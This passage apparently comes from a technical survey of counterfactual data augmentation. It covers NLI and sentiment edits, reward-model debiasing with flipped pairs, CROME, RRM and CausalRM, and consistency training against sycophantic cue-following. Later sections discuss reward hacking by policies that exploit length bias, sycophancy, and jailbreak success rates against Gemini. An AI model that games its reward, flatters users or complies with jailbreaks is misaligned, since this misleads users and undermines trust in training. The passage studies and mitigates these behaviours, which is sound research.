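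When Joshi and He kept the training set at 1,400 examples and added more types of edit, accuracy rose on MNLI, an inference dataset with more varied texts. Adding more edits without regard to type worked less well. Edited data gave higher MNLI accuracy than ordinary SNLI data only when there were fewer than about 2,000 training examples. The advantage also depended on the model. In one comparison, edits raised BERT's accuracy from 59.7% to 60.2% but lowered RoBERTa's from 73.8% to 70.0%. A better-pretrained model can apparently learn more of the intended features from ordinary examples, so it loses more when edits make those features uninformative.

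Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, had already found no benefit from edited examples with a larger training set. They trained RoBERTa separately on 8,300 originals and edits, on 8,300 ordinary SNLI examples, and on the 1,700 originals alone. On MNLI, training on the originals and edits worked better than training on the originals alone, but no better than training on the ordinary examples. The edited set had 42,500 distinct four-word sequences and the ordinary set had 60,200, which is expected because four of every five examples in the edited set are small changes to the fifth. If an edit takes a worker about as long as a new example, as earlier work they cite suggests, the money is better spent on new examples.

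The edits helped on sentiment but not on inference, plausibly because the two tasks differ in their number of intended features. Sentiment depends mostly on evaluative language, and an editor has to change most of that language to reverse a whole review. Whether a hypothesis follows from a premise can depend on a number, a place, an action or a single "not", and an editor can change the label by changing any one of them.

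### Edits from retrieval and language models

If lack of variety is the main limit, a model that suggests unusual edits may be more useful than one that imitates the usual ones. *CORE*, by Dixit, Paranjape and colleagues (2022), retrieves text before editing. Its retriever consists of two BERT encoders trained on human-written pairs of original and edited texts. They learn to find the edited version of a text and avoid paraphrases of the original. For a negative film review, the retriever searches about 8 million sentences from other reviews and returns those expressing the opposite view, such as praise for a different film. The method reduces these sentences to a list of keywords, and GPT-3 uses the keywords to rewrite the original review, guided by four worked demonstrations and the instructions that Kaushik and colleagues gave their workers.

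Dixit and colleagues added 1,700 such edits to the IMDb training data and fine-tuned DeBERTa, another pretrained language model. The first three columns show accuracy on other sentiment datasets, and the last on human-edited IMDb reviews.

| Added to the training data | SST2, film-review sentences | Senti140, tweets | Yelp reviews | Edited IMDb reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 84.6 | 75.3 | 90.0 | 83.8 |
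| Unedited Amazon film reviews | 73.2 | 69.7 | 84.5 | 84.4 |
| Human edits | 88.2 | 75.8 | 91.3 | 88.5 |
| GPT-3 edits without retrieval | 88.4 | 75.9 | 92.3 | 86.2 |
| *CORE* edits | 90.8 | 78.1 | 92.0 | 86.4 |

Human edits helped most on test reviews that people had edited in the same way, and *CORE* did best on two of the three other datasets. Retrieval made more difference on natural language inference. Accuracy on HANS, a test set designed to expose models that rely on counting shared words, was 68.2% without edits, 72.6% with *CORE* and 64.4% with GPT-3 alone. GPT-3 alone changed a negation in 1,400 of its edits, about twice as often as *CORE*. The retriever still has to learn from human-edited pairs, so *CORE* mostly adds to a human dataset rather than replacing it.

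People can also use the retrieved sentences when writing counterfactuals. In an experiment with 200 MNLI examples, workers who saw them wrote edits that differed more from the original text. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) drops the requirement that edits be minimal and allows larger rewrites that still resemble the source. Larger rewrites add more varied language, but they may also change more features besides the intended one.

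*People Make Better Edits* (Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues, 2023) compared human and machine edits for training classifiers to detect sexism and hate speech. The machine edits came from Polyjuice (a fine-tuned GPT-2), Flan-T5 and ChatGPT. Edits made up a quarter of each training set for sexism and half of each one for hate speech, and the total size stayed the same. On hate-speech data from other sources, RoBERTa did best when trained with human edits and second best with ChatGPT's. For sexism, it did best with a mixture of human and machine edits. Models trained with edits from Polyjuice and Flan-T5 generalized poorly, mainly because many of those edits did not change the correct label. For example, Flan-T5 changed "more" to "less" in "Men are more willing to take risks than women", which left it a sexist generalization.

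### Editing the spurious feature instead

All the edits so far change the intended feature and the label. An edit can instead change the spurious feature and keep the label. *On Counterfactual Data Augmentation Under Confounding* (2023), which generates edited images, shows that intervening on either feature is enough to remove the statistical dependence between the two. But to change the spurious feature, someone must first identify it and have a way to change it without changing anything else.

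Counterfactual examples are difficult to write when the spurious feature is a style of writing. *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization* (Feder, Wald and colleagues, 2023) studies classifiers that read clinical notes. Hospitals send patients with certain conditions to certain caregivers, so a caregiver's style predicts the diagnosis, but only within that hospital. The ideal training set would contain each patient's note as every caregiver would have written it, with the same label on all versions of the note. A language model asked to imitate a caregiver can mistake content for style. If one caregiver mostly sees patients with high blood pressure, the model may treat blood-pressure readings as part of that caregiver's style and invent some for other patients.

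Feder and colleagues therefore use the rest of the patient's record. To estimate the discharge summary that caregiver C would have written for patient A, they look for a patient B whose summary C did write, and who had similar medications and laboratory results to A and the same caregiver at an earlier stage. They convert the notes to vectors, subtract B's earlier note from B's summary, and add the difference to A's earlier note. A classifier can then train on the resulting vector with A's label. The estimate is valid if the two patients' notes would have changed in the same way under C, and if the record contains everything that affects both the choice of caregiver and the text.

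On notes from other hospitals, the method identified clinical conditions with more than 7 points higher precision and more than 8 points higher recall than ordinary training. It also did better than reweighting the data, invariant risk minimization and group DRO. A second experiment used restaurant reviews in which mentioning food had a 0.72 correlation with the rating. A language model rewrote each review in the style of matched reviews that differed in whether they mentioned food.

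| Training method | Accuracy with the spurious relation |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.64 |
| Reweighting | 0.68 |
| Language-model examples without matching | 0.62 |
| Matched edits | 0.75 |

Reweighting uses the same knowledge of the spurious feature and needs no edits, so it is natural to try first. It works less well when a group is rare. To make bird and background independent in Waterbirds, it must count each of the 56 waterbirds on land about 15 times, which also multiplies the influence of anything peculiar to those 56 pictures. Accurate edits would instead produce a land version of each of the 1,057 waterbirds on water. Feder and colleagues derive error bounds that reflect this difference, with an extra term for edits that miss their target. In their simulations, reweighting did better only when the edits were badly corrupted.

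### Using the pair as a signal

Ordinary training treats an original and its edit as two separate examples and ignores the fact that they belong together. Gradient supervision, which Teney, Abbasnejad and van den Hengel proposed in 2020 in *Learning What Makes a Difference from Counterfactual Examples and Gradient Supervision*, uses that connection. Let x be an example, x′ its edit with a different label, and g the gradient of the model's score for the new label with respect to the input x. The training loss gets an extra term,

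1 − cos(g, x′ − x),

which is zero when the direction that most increases the new label's score is the direction of the edit.

For the toy classifier, changing a waterbird on water, (1, 2), into a landbird on water, (−1, 2), gives the direction (−2, 0). The gradient of the "landbird" score is −w, so the extra term is zero only if w is a positive multiple of (1, 0). A single pair is therefore enough to exclude the background. In a nonlinear network, the constraint holds only near the examples. For text, the direction has to be the difference between representations, since words can't be subtracted. The method also shares the weaknesses of the edits it uses, so if editors changed only the verb, the extra term pushes the model to respond only to the verb.

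*PairCFR* (2024) addresses this problem with a contrastive loss that pushes apart the representations of an original example and its edited version, and pulls together those of examples with the same label. Examples with the same label differ in many words, so the loss is meant to make the model use more of the text than the edited part.

Invariance Pair Guidance (2025) computes a corrective gradient from pairs that differ only in the spurious feature and combines it with the ordinary gradient. The toy classifier's outputs for a waterbird on water and on land differ by four times the background weight, so any step that shrinks the difference also shrinks that weight. Training on such pairs leaves the model's use of unedited intended features intact, which label-changing edits can't guarantee, but it removes reliance only on the spurious feature that someone chose to vary.

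### Decisions when collecting edits

What to edit depends on what the supervisor knows. Someone who can name the spurious feature and change it cleanly should vary it and keep the label, because this does not risk weakening the model's use of any intended feature. Someone who understands the task but not the model's shortcut can still write label-changing edits, but should make them varied, for example by listing the types of edit that could change the label, such as changing a number, a negation or a place, and asking for edits of each type. Testing the model on a type left out of training shows whether the list was broad enough.

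The proportion of edits also matters. In the linear model, an unedited intended feature loses all its weight because every example has an edited partner. When Joshi and He trained on 7,000 inference examples, only 10% of them edits of a single type, the model no longer did consistently worse on other types. Average accuracy across all edit types rose from 71.4% to about 73%. Unedited data protects the intended features that editors missed, but it also preserves some of the spurious relations.

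Someone also has to check the labels. Two members of Sen and colleagues' team labelled 600 machine edits without seeing the originals. ChatGPT had failed to change the label in 14% of its edits for sexism and 42% for hate speech. Across all three models the figures were 57% and 70%, so Polyjuice and Flan-T5 together failed about four times in five. Dixit and colleagues found that about 40% of *CORE*'s edits had wrong labels and still measured gains, but they added a small number of edits to a large dataset, so the wrong labels made up less than 3% of the IMDb training data. If edits were half the data, the same error rate would mislabel a fifth of it. Current language models are much stronger and probably fail less often, but each failed edit gives the classifier two nearly identical texts with opposite labels, which teaches it that the trivial difference between them matters.

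Edits can also introduce new spurious features. The easiest way to make a hypothesis contradict its premise is to insert "not", and contradiction is even more common among hypotheses with a negation in the SNLI edits than in the originals. Joshi and He tested the effect by adding "and false is not true" to hypotheses, which leaves the correct answer unchanged. Accuracy was 57.5% after training on ordinary examples and 49.6% after training on edits. Huang and colleagues found that training with the edits gave lower accuracy on this test than even training on the 1,700 originals alone. In hate-speech data, editors often make a harmless post hateful by adding the name of a group, which can teach a classifier to flag any post that mentions that group.

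Editing can also leave traces. BERT could tell original film reviews from revised ones 77.3% of the time. This does little harm if edits go equally in both directions, because a trace of editing then predicts neither label. The sexism edits all went from sexist to not sexist, so any trace of editing would predict "not sexist". Counting how often each inserted word occurs with each label before training can reveal problems such as the one with "not".

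## Counterfactual pairs for reward models

Edited examples can also correct a reward model, whose training data consist of comparisons between responses. The model gives each response to a prompt a score r, and the Bradley-Terry formula converts two scores into the probability that a person prefers the first response, σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible. Any property more common in chosen responses than in rejected ones helps predict those choices, so length, formatting or flattery can raise a score even when it was not the reason for the choice.

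*RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) found that the chosen response was the longer one in around 60% of 700,000 comparisons. A language model trained to maximize a reward learned from such data can then get higher scores by writing longer responses that are no better, which is a form of reward hacking.

### Five biases compared with human preferences

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, studied five features: length, structure (lists instead of prose), jargon, sycophancy (validating the user's views) and vagueness (many broad claims instead of a few specific ones). For each feature, they had GPT-4o answer 100 queries. They then used the RATE protocol to create pairs, each containing one rewrite that amplifies the feature and a second that removes it. Three people judged each pair by majority vote.

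The paper uses two measures. Skew is the share of pairs in which the model prefers the version with the feature. The miscalibration rate is the share of pairs in which the model's preference differs from the human majority's. An ideal model has a miscalibration rate of zero and the same skew as people, who may have good reasons to like a list. A model can match people's skew and still disagree with them on every pair. If people prefer the list in 50 pairs out of 100 and the model prefers it in the other 50, both have a skew of 50%, but the miscalibration rate is 100%.

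The researchers tested four reward models trained on the Skywork collection of comparisons. On average, the models preferred the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, compared with 33.7% for people. They preferred the version with more jargon in 47.5% of pairs, while people did in 20.9%. The models preferred structured responses 89.5% of the time, about as often as people did. The average miscalibration rate over the five features was 39.4%.

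The result for jargon suggests how such a bias arises. In a sample of 2,500 Skywork comparisons, annotators chose the response with jargon 54.4% of the time when the other had none. People liked jargon much less when the rewrites isolated it, so in the original data it probably accompanied something else that they valued.

Human judgments are an unreliable standard for some features. After the researchers set aside ties and split votes, their agreement rates imply that all three judges agreed on only 14 of 89 length pairs and 19 of 85 sycophancy pairs. Judges answering at random would agree about as often. Agreement was much higher on vagueness, at 56 of 98 pairs, but the paper's own authors judged those pairs.

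### Flipped pairs and overcorrection

To correct the models, Bharadwaj and colleagues took Skywork comparisons in which neither response had the feature and used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected response. The original chosen response should still be preferred. They fine-tuned the reward models on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs per feature. For structure and jargon, they also added some ordinary conversations.

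Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average absolute difference between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5% to 10.0%. Scores on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model ranks the better of two responses higher, hardly changed. The averages hide large differences between features, shown here in percentage points:

| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration | 95% interval for miscalibration |
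|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |

Miscalibration clearly fell only for vagueness and jargon. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy, but with only 100 pairs per feature, both increases could be due to chance, as could the decrease for length.

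Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the increases to overcorrection. Before fine-tuning, the models favored structure about as much as people did and sycophancy somewhat less. Fine-tuning then reduced both preferences.

The flipped pairs make this likely because the feature appears only in losing responses. Suppose the chosen response is better by 1 point and the model adds w points for a list. The loss on a flipped pair is −log σ(1 − w), which pushes w down with strength σ(w − 1). This is 0.50 when w is 1, 0.27 when w is 0 and 0.12 when w is −1. The flipped pairs contain no information about how much people like lists, so training keeps lowering w after the unearned bonus is gone, and the model starts to penalize lists.

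It is therefore worth measuring human skew first and correcting only the features on which the model disagrees with people. A joint run covered only length, jargon and vagueness, with 500 flipped pairs for each. Skew fell to about 23% for jargon, close to the human figure, but only to 45.2% for length, still more than 11 points above the human figure for that feature. RewardBench accuracy dropped by about 0.9%.

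### Naming what should matter

Flipped pairs require someone to name each bias. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, instead name the attributes that should matter and try to make the model indifferent to everything else. Their method, CROME, has five steps:

1. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash in the main experiments, lists the attributes that should determine the quality of an answer, such as accuracy or relevance.
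2. It rewrites answers to make them better or worse on one attribute, changing as little else as possible. The original and the rewrite form a causal pair, and the better version wins.
3. Pairs of answers, both original and rewritten, get a new question that has nothing to do with them. These are neutral pairs, and their label is a tie.
4. An ordinary reward model scores the new pairs, and the researchers keep those on which it is wrong or uncertain.
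5. The final reward model trains on the original comparisons and the new pairs together.

Suppose the question is "Why is the sky blue?" and the answer explains that air scatters blue light more than red. A less accurate rewrite would claim that air scatters red light more than blue. The two texts have the same length and tone, so the reward model can learn to prefer the original only from the difference in content.

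Other edits change more than the intended attribute. If the rewriter makes the answer more complete by explaining why the sky isn't violet, the answer also gets longer, and training on the causal pair rewards both changes. A neutral pair puts the short and long versions under an unrelated question, such as "How do I change a bicycle tyre?" Neither version answers that question, so the tie teaches the model not to reward extra length alone.

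For a tie, the loss is −½[log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)], where Δ is the difference between the scores. This loss is lowest when Δ is zero, so ties, unlike the flipped pairs, don't push the model to penalize length. The paper's formula has the opposite sign, which must be a mistake because it would reward large differences.

However, the neutral pairs only help if a model that learns to ignore a feature on irrelevant questions also ignores it on relevant ones. A model could satisfy both kinds of pair by rewarding length only when the answer is on topic. Neutral pairs also can't do much about a feature that depends on the question, such as agreement with an opinion the user stated, because that agreement disappears when the question changes.

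### Recombining responses across prompts

RRM, an earlier method, shuffles the dataset so that each prompt also appears with responses written for other prompts. It needs no rewriting or list of attributes. If both responses in a comparison were written for the prompt, the original label stands; if only one was, that one is preferred; and if neither was, the comparison is labeled a tie.

A long response that won under its own prompt now loses under other prompts, so long responses appear among both the winners and the losers. The same is true of any other property that doesn't depend on the prompt, even one nobody has noticed. The second rule assumes that even a rejected response is better than one written for a different prompt. Liu and colleagues generated up to 14 new comparisons for each original. After keeping only those on which an ordinary reward model performed poorly, they had 2.4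 million in total.

The table gives RewardBench accuracy, averaged equally over its four categories, for reward models built on Gemma-2-9B. The last row shows causal decomposition, a method from *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026).

| Experiment | Ordinary reward model | RRM | Newer method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, 700,000 comparisons | 80.6 | 84.2 | – |
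| Srivastava and colleagues, UltraFeedback data | 81.2 | 82.5 | 87.8 (CROME) |
| Lu and colleagues, 70,000 comparisons | 83.1 | 84.4 | 85.4 (causal decomposition) |

Scores are comparable only within a row, because the training data and the form of the reward model differ between rows. In the first row, accuracy rose from 51.5% to 65.6% on "Chat Hard" but fell from 94.6% to 90.6% on reasoning. CROME's advantage over RRM came mostly from safety (12.4 points) and reasoning (7.1 points). With Qwen2.5-7B as the base and the same pairwise form of reward model, CROME's overall advantage was only 1.1 points.

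Srivastava and colleagues also used reWordBench, which changes the inputs in ways that should not affect the ranking, such as paraphrasing or adding irrelevant text. CROME did better than the other two on 21 of 23 such changes. It still led on average when Gemma-3-27B, a smaller open model, replaced Gemini as the editor, so the gain doesn't depend entirely on a powerful editor. Every version with neutral pairs beat the version with causal pairs alone, whereas dropping the ties from RRM made little difference.

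### Separating the representation

Two methods from 2026 change how the reward model learns without changing the responses. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang et al., 2026) splits the network's internal representation of a response into two parts. Its model, CausalRM, computes the reward only from the first, "causal" part. A second predictor learns to predict people's preferences from the other part, while the network learns to make those predictions fail. A decoder must reconstruct the original representation from both parts, which keeps the network from discarding information, and a penalty limits how much each part carries.

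It is unclear why this should remove spurious features. Length predicts the training labels, so the second predictor could use it, and the objective therefore encourages the causal part to encode length along with real quality. The limit on information may remove some of the length signal, but evidence for the method has to come from experiments.

In one experiment, Yang and colleagues added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the chosen responses and 20% of the rejected ones in the training data. Compared with training on clean data, this lowered the ordinary reward model's accuracy by 11.4 points and CausalRM's by 1.7 points on test comparisons where the phrase no longer indicated the better response. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, a 2025 paper on a related method, also reports that its method is robust to an inserted phrase of agreement.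 A fixed phrase is probably easier to ignore than real flattery, which takes many forms.

Causal decomposition measures how well a response reflects its prompt. Lu and colleagues train a decoder to reconstruct a representation of the prompt from the response alone, using four responses to each prompt so that quirks of style average out. The reconstruction error then enters the training loss,

−log σ((r_c − r_r) + k(s_c − s_r)),

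where r is the reward, s is the reconstruction error, k is a constant, and c and r mark the chosen and rejected responses. If the chosen response reflects the prompt less well than the rejected one, the added term is positive and the model learns less from that comparison. If it reflects the prompt better, the model learns more.

The decoder preferred an original response to a longer or more flattering rewrite in 87.7% of cases. It could not tell chosen responses from rejected ones (48.7%, about chance), so it adds information that the preference labels don't contain. The paper's main gain on RewardBench, from 83.22% to 86.83%, is for the 9B model and weights the categories by size. For the 2B model, RRM had the higher weighted average, 75.5% against 74.5%. Safety accuracy fell at both sizes, from 83.2% to 79.1% for the 2B model. A good refusal doesn't do what the prompt asks, so it can look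 off topic. Lu and colleagues turn off the extra term in extreme cases, which only partly solves the problem.

### Who decides which attributes matter

All these methods depend on a judgement about which features matter. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, the researchers made this judgement themselves, and the result for structure shows that people can like a feature the researchers listed as a bias. CROME uses a language model to make the judgement. If that model treats thoroughness as a mark of quality, the causal pairs will train the reward model to prefer thorough answers, whether or not users want them. RRM and causal decomposition assume that only a response's relation to the prompt matters, which excludes bold type but not agreement with the user's opinions. *RewardExplainer* (2026) also uses a model to propose the biases, then builds flipped pairs from them.

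### Optimizing a policy against the corrected model

A benchmark tests a reward model on a fixed set of responses, but a language model in training, called the policy, can shift towards whatever responses the reward model overrates, including kinds that were rare in the comparisons. Bharadwaj and colleagues did not train a policy. Srivastava and colleagues, and Lu and colleagues, tested best-of-N selection, which samples N responses and keeps the one with the highest score. With N = 32 and GPT-4 as the judge, CROME's selections beat RRM's in 45% of cases and lost in 22%. With N = 8, causal decomposition raised the length-adjusted win rate from 48.3% to 49.9% and left the raw win rate unchanged.

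Liu and colleagues also trained policies with direct preference optimization (DPO), using pairs of responses that the reward model had ranked best and worst. Replacing the ordinary reward model with RRM raised the length-adjusted win rate from 33.5% to 52.5%. The raw win rate rose only from 41.1% to 43.3%, while the average response shrank from 2,416 to 1,723 characters. ODIN, a method that corrects only for length, reached a length-adjusted win rate of 48.3%, so length probably accounts for most of the gain. The test was also mild because the reward model ranked the responses only once, before training, so the policy had no chance to find the reward model's remaining flaws.

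Yang and colleagues ran a harder test with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm in which the reward model keeps scoring new responses as the policy changes. On mathematics problems, they could compare the reward with the correct answers. GoalRM and InfoRM are earlier attempts to learn better representations for reward models.

| Reward model | Accuracy on comparisons | Policy's accuracy on problems after PPO |
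|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | 66.9 |
| Ordinary | 67.9 | 67.8 |
| GoalRM | 68.3 | 72.5 |
| InfoRM | 66.1 | 48.0 |
| CausalRM | 70.1 | 74.0 |

InfoRM was less than 2 points worse than the ordinary model on comparisons, but its policy ended up 20 points worse, and its predicted reward diverged sharply from the true accuracy during training. CausalRM kept its gain after optimization here, though its lead over GoalRM was small. *R-Align* (2026) also compared two reward models with similar benchmark scores and found that one model's policy kept improving while the other's collapsed. *RewardBench 2* (2025) concludes that benchmark accuracy is useful for best-of-N selection but not sufficient for reinforcement learning. The RewardBench gains of CROME and causal decomposition are therefore weak evidence about how a policy would behave under PPO.

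*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that when a reward model relies on several correlated spurious features, removing one redirects the policy towards the others. It also cites work in which two corrections for length lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators preferred the longer response. Someone who corrects a reward model for length should therefore measure the other features again after training the policy, and include prompts that need a long answer.

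## Training a language model to ignore a cue

Sycophancy can come from a reward model that overrates agreement, but a trainer can also correct it in the language model directly. A cue is text in a prompt that points to an answer without giving evidence for it, such as "I think the answer is B". Language models often switch to the answer a cue names, even on questions they get right without it. Consistency training pairs a clean prompt with the same prompt plus a cue, and trains the model to give the same answer to the prompt with the cue as it gave to the clean one.

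Adding a cue should leave the label unchanged, unlike the edits that crowd workers wrote to flip the labels of film reviews. The supervisor has to supply the cues but not the correct answers, because the training target is the model's own answer to the prompt without the cue, even when that answer is wrong.

### What each variant matches

Let x be the clean prompt and x′ the same prompt with a cue. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) works on the output text. The starting model writes an answer y to x, and fine-tuning then minimizes

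−Σₜ log p(yₜ | x′, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

which makes the model more likely to write y in response to x′.

Activation consistency training (ACT) works on the model's internal state. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, introduced it. At each layer, a language model computes a vector of activations for every token, and ACT minimizes the average over layers ℓ and tokens t of

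‖h_ℓt(x′) − h⁰_ℓt(x)‖²,

where h⁰ stands for the starting model's activations, which stay fixed. The average covers only the tokens that the two prompts share at the end, because training on all positions was unstable. As a first test of the idea, the researchers copied the clean activations into a small open model, Gemma 2 2B, while it processed prompts with cues. It avoided the user's wrong answer 86% of the time, compared with 49% normally.

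Attention consistency training (AttCT) matches the attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. Its loss uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence to measure how far apart each attention head's weight distributions over the question are in the two prompts.

Rate-matching consistency training (RMCT) uses reinforcement learning. The model answers each question many times with the cue and many times without it. Let p̂ be the share of answers that name the cued option when the cue is present, and p_ref the share when it is absent. Each answer given with the cue then earns the reward

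−(p̂ − p_ref)(c − p̂),

where c is 1 if the answer names the cued option and 0 otherwise. If the cue raises the share from 20% to 60%, answers that name the cued option earn −0.16 and all others earn +0.24. When the two shares are equal, every reward is zero.

BCT fixes its target texts before training starts. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, have the model write new answers to x′ at every step. A frozen copy of the starting model scores each token as if it were part of an answer to x. Training reduces the average of

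log p(yₜ | x′, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) − log p⁰(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where p⁰ is the frozen copy. The corrections therefore apply to text that the model currently produces.

### Results with wrong suggestions

Irpan and colleagues trained four open models and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with its reasoning turned off, on questions where the user preferred an incorrect option. They tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. The table shows the percentage of questions on which each model avoided the wrong option the user suggested.

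| Model | Before training | BCT | ACT | Fine-tuning on an older model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 61.7 | 64.0 | 61.8 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 80.0 | 82.4 | 70.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 74.0 | 73.3 | 64.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 79.5 | 80.1 | 73.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 89.2 | 86.7 | 81.4 |

The open models gained roughly 10 to 15 points with either method. Gemini gained 3.2 points with BCT, while its 0.7-point gain with ACT is within the margin of error. ACT also lowered Gemini's accuracy on ordinary MMLU questions from 90.3% to 87.8%. Fine-tuning Gemini on answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much weaker model, lowered that accuracy to 66.4%, which supports training a model on its own answers.

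The researchers applied the same methods to jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. On one test set, BCT reduced the success rate of jailbreaks against Gemini from 67.8% to 2.9%, and ACT reduced it to 52.2%. But after BCT, Gemini answered only 73.1% of a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, down from 98.1%, while after ACT it still answered 95.2%. Every training target was a refusal, so the data contained no similar-looking prompts that the model should answer.

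Han and colleagues compared fixed and on-policy targets on three reasoning models. On average, the models chose the user's wrong answer 15.4% of the time before training, 11.2% after training with fixed targets and 8.1% after on-policy training. Training with fixed targets also lowered the scores of one of the models, gpt-oss-20b, by between 15 and 35 points on three general benchmarks, while on-policy training kept them within about 7 points of where they started. The on-policy method needs more computation because the model has to generate new answers throughout training.

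Both papers measured sycophancy only with cues that suggested a wrong answer, so a model that ignored every suggestion would score as well as one that could tell good suggestions from bad ones.

### Cues that name the correct answer

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, tested for this difference. They trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B with BCT, ACT, AttCT and RMCT on the same 1,213 multiple-choice questions. Each training prompt began with a suggested answer, which was correct for 239 of the questions. Of the 27 scored outcomes, 14 matched the predictions they wrote down before running the experiments.

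The first table shows how often a wrong cue made a model give the cued answer to questions it answers correctly without a cue. It gives the rate for the type of cue used in training and the average rate over five new types, such as an earlier answer planted in the conversation.

| Training | Gemma, trained cue | Gemma, new cues | Llama, trained cue | Llama, new cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 55% | 56% | 42% |
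| BCT | 12% | 42% | 35% | 42% |
| ACT | 24% | 48% | 24% | 33% |
| AttCT | 26% | 49% | 27% | 35% |
| RMCT | 9% | 28% | 4% | 19% |

All four methods worked on the trained cue, and RMCT transferred best to new ones. On Gemma, some of RMCT's advantage comes from a bias toward answering D, which the model chose on 54% of questions that had no cue. This bias makes the model appear to resist cues for the other letters. BCT made both models more likely to follow one new type of cue, an argument for a wrong option. Llama followed this cue 51% of the time before BCT and 74% after.

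Fine-tuning Gemma on the clean answers used in BCT, with no cue in the prompts, lowered the trained-cue rate from 49% to 24%, so part of BCT's effect on Gemma does not come from pairing prompts. The same fine-tuning raised Llama's rate slightly.

To test correct cues, Gupta and colleagues used questions that the model answered wrongly without a cue, both before and after training. They added a cue before the answer options, naming either the correct answer or another wrong one. The table shows how often the model gave the cued answer before and after training.

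| Training | Gemma, correct cue | Gemma, wrong cue | Llama, correct cue | Llama, wrong cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCT | 62% → 6% | 57% → 5% | 63% → 24% | 57% → 17% |
| ACT | 66% → 9% | 58% → 4% | 66% → 18% | 57% → 15% |
| AttCT | 66% → 12% | 59% → 8% | 66% → 21% | 56% → 17% |
| RMCT | 61% → 11% | 56% → 4% | 58% → 5% | 56% → 5% |

Correct cues lost about as much influence as wrong ones. The researchers had not planned this comparison, but they had predicted that every method would make the models follow correct cues less often, which happened in every training run. The original models followed correct cues only slightly more often than wrong ones, so they had little ability to tell the two apart.

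Whether this loss matters depends on how often users are right. For cues before the options, ACT prevents about 41 errors per 100 wrong suggestions on questions Gemma knows, but loses about 57 correct answers per 100 correct suggestions on questions Gemma doesn't know. At these rates, if Gemma answers half the questions correctly without help and users' suggestions are equally reliable on easy and hard questions, training lowers overall accuracy when users are right more than about 42% of the time.

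Both models are small and answered without reasoning first. Gupta and colleagues cite a study in which two 32B reasoning models, trained with a target equivalent to BCT's, also became less likely to agree with a user who suggested the correct answer.

### Cues in a new position

The same researchers then moved the cues to different positions in the prompt. This table shows the percentage by which each method reduced wrong-cue following at each position. A negative number means the trained model followed wrong cues more than the original did.

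| Model and method | Before the question (as in training) | Just before the options | Just after the options | End of the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, BCT | 95 | 89 | 40 | 18 |
| Gemma, ACT | 92 | 79 | 13 | 9 |
| Gemma, AttCT | 91 | 78 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemma, RMCT | 92 | 92 | 54 | 38 |
| Llama, BCT | 72 | 46 | −15 | −21 |
| Llama, ACT | 93 | 70 | 10 | 7 |
| Llama, AttCT | 92 | 67 | 7 | 5 |
| Llama, RMCT | 97 | 92 | 75 | 62 |

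Cues near the end of the prompt also influenced the original models more, but this doesn't explain the pattern. Among combinations of wording and position that the original Llama followed about equally often, ACT removed 82% of the effect when the cue came before the options and 17% when it came after them. Llama trained with RMCT was the clearest exception to the pattern. Gemma's RMCT results for cues after the options are largely due to its preference for option D.

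Placing the training cues at all four positions largely solved the problem for BCT on Gemma, removing 93% of wrong-cue following for cues at the end of the prompt. On Llama, it removed 55% for cues in that position, but its effect on cues before the question fell from 72% to 38%. On both models, correct cues still lost at least as much influence as wrong ones.

### The attention heads that carry cues

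Gupta and colleagues had earlier identified a few attention heads that carry a cue's influence to the answer. To see whether training had removed this mechanism, they took the cases where a wrong cue still changed a trained model's correct answer, and replaced these heads' activations with their values from the prompt without the cue. This restored the correct answer in 60% to 91% of cases, compared with 82% for the original Gemma and 65% for the original Llama. Replacing randomly chosen heads in the same layers restored at most 12%. Most of these remaining errors involved cue types that were not in the training data, so it is less surprising that the old mechanism still produced them. The heads also accounted for most of the errors on the trained cue, but there were few such errors.

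They also copied the trained attention weights into the original model, one block of layers at a time. For ACT and AttCT, copying either of the two blocks before these heads reproduced 49% to 73% of the improvement, while copying the layers after them reproduced at most 8%. These methods therefore seem to weaken the cue's signal before it reaches the heads. Irpan and colleagues had concluded that BCT and ACT learn different solutions, because ACT reduces the distance between activations, whereas BCT increased it. Both findings can be true, because two methods could change the activations differently and still leave the same heads in use.

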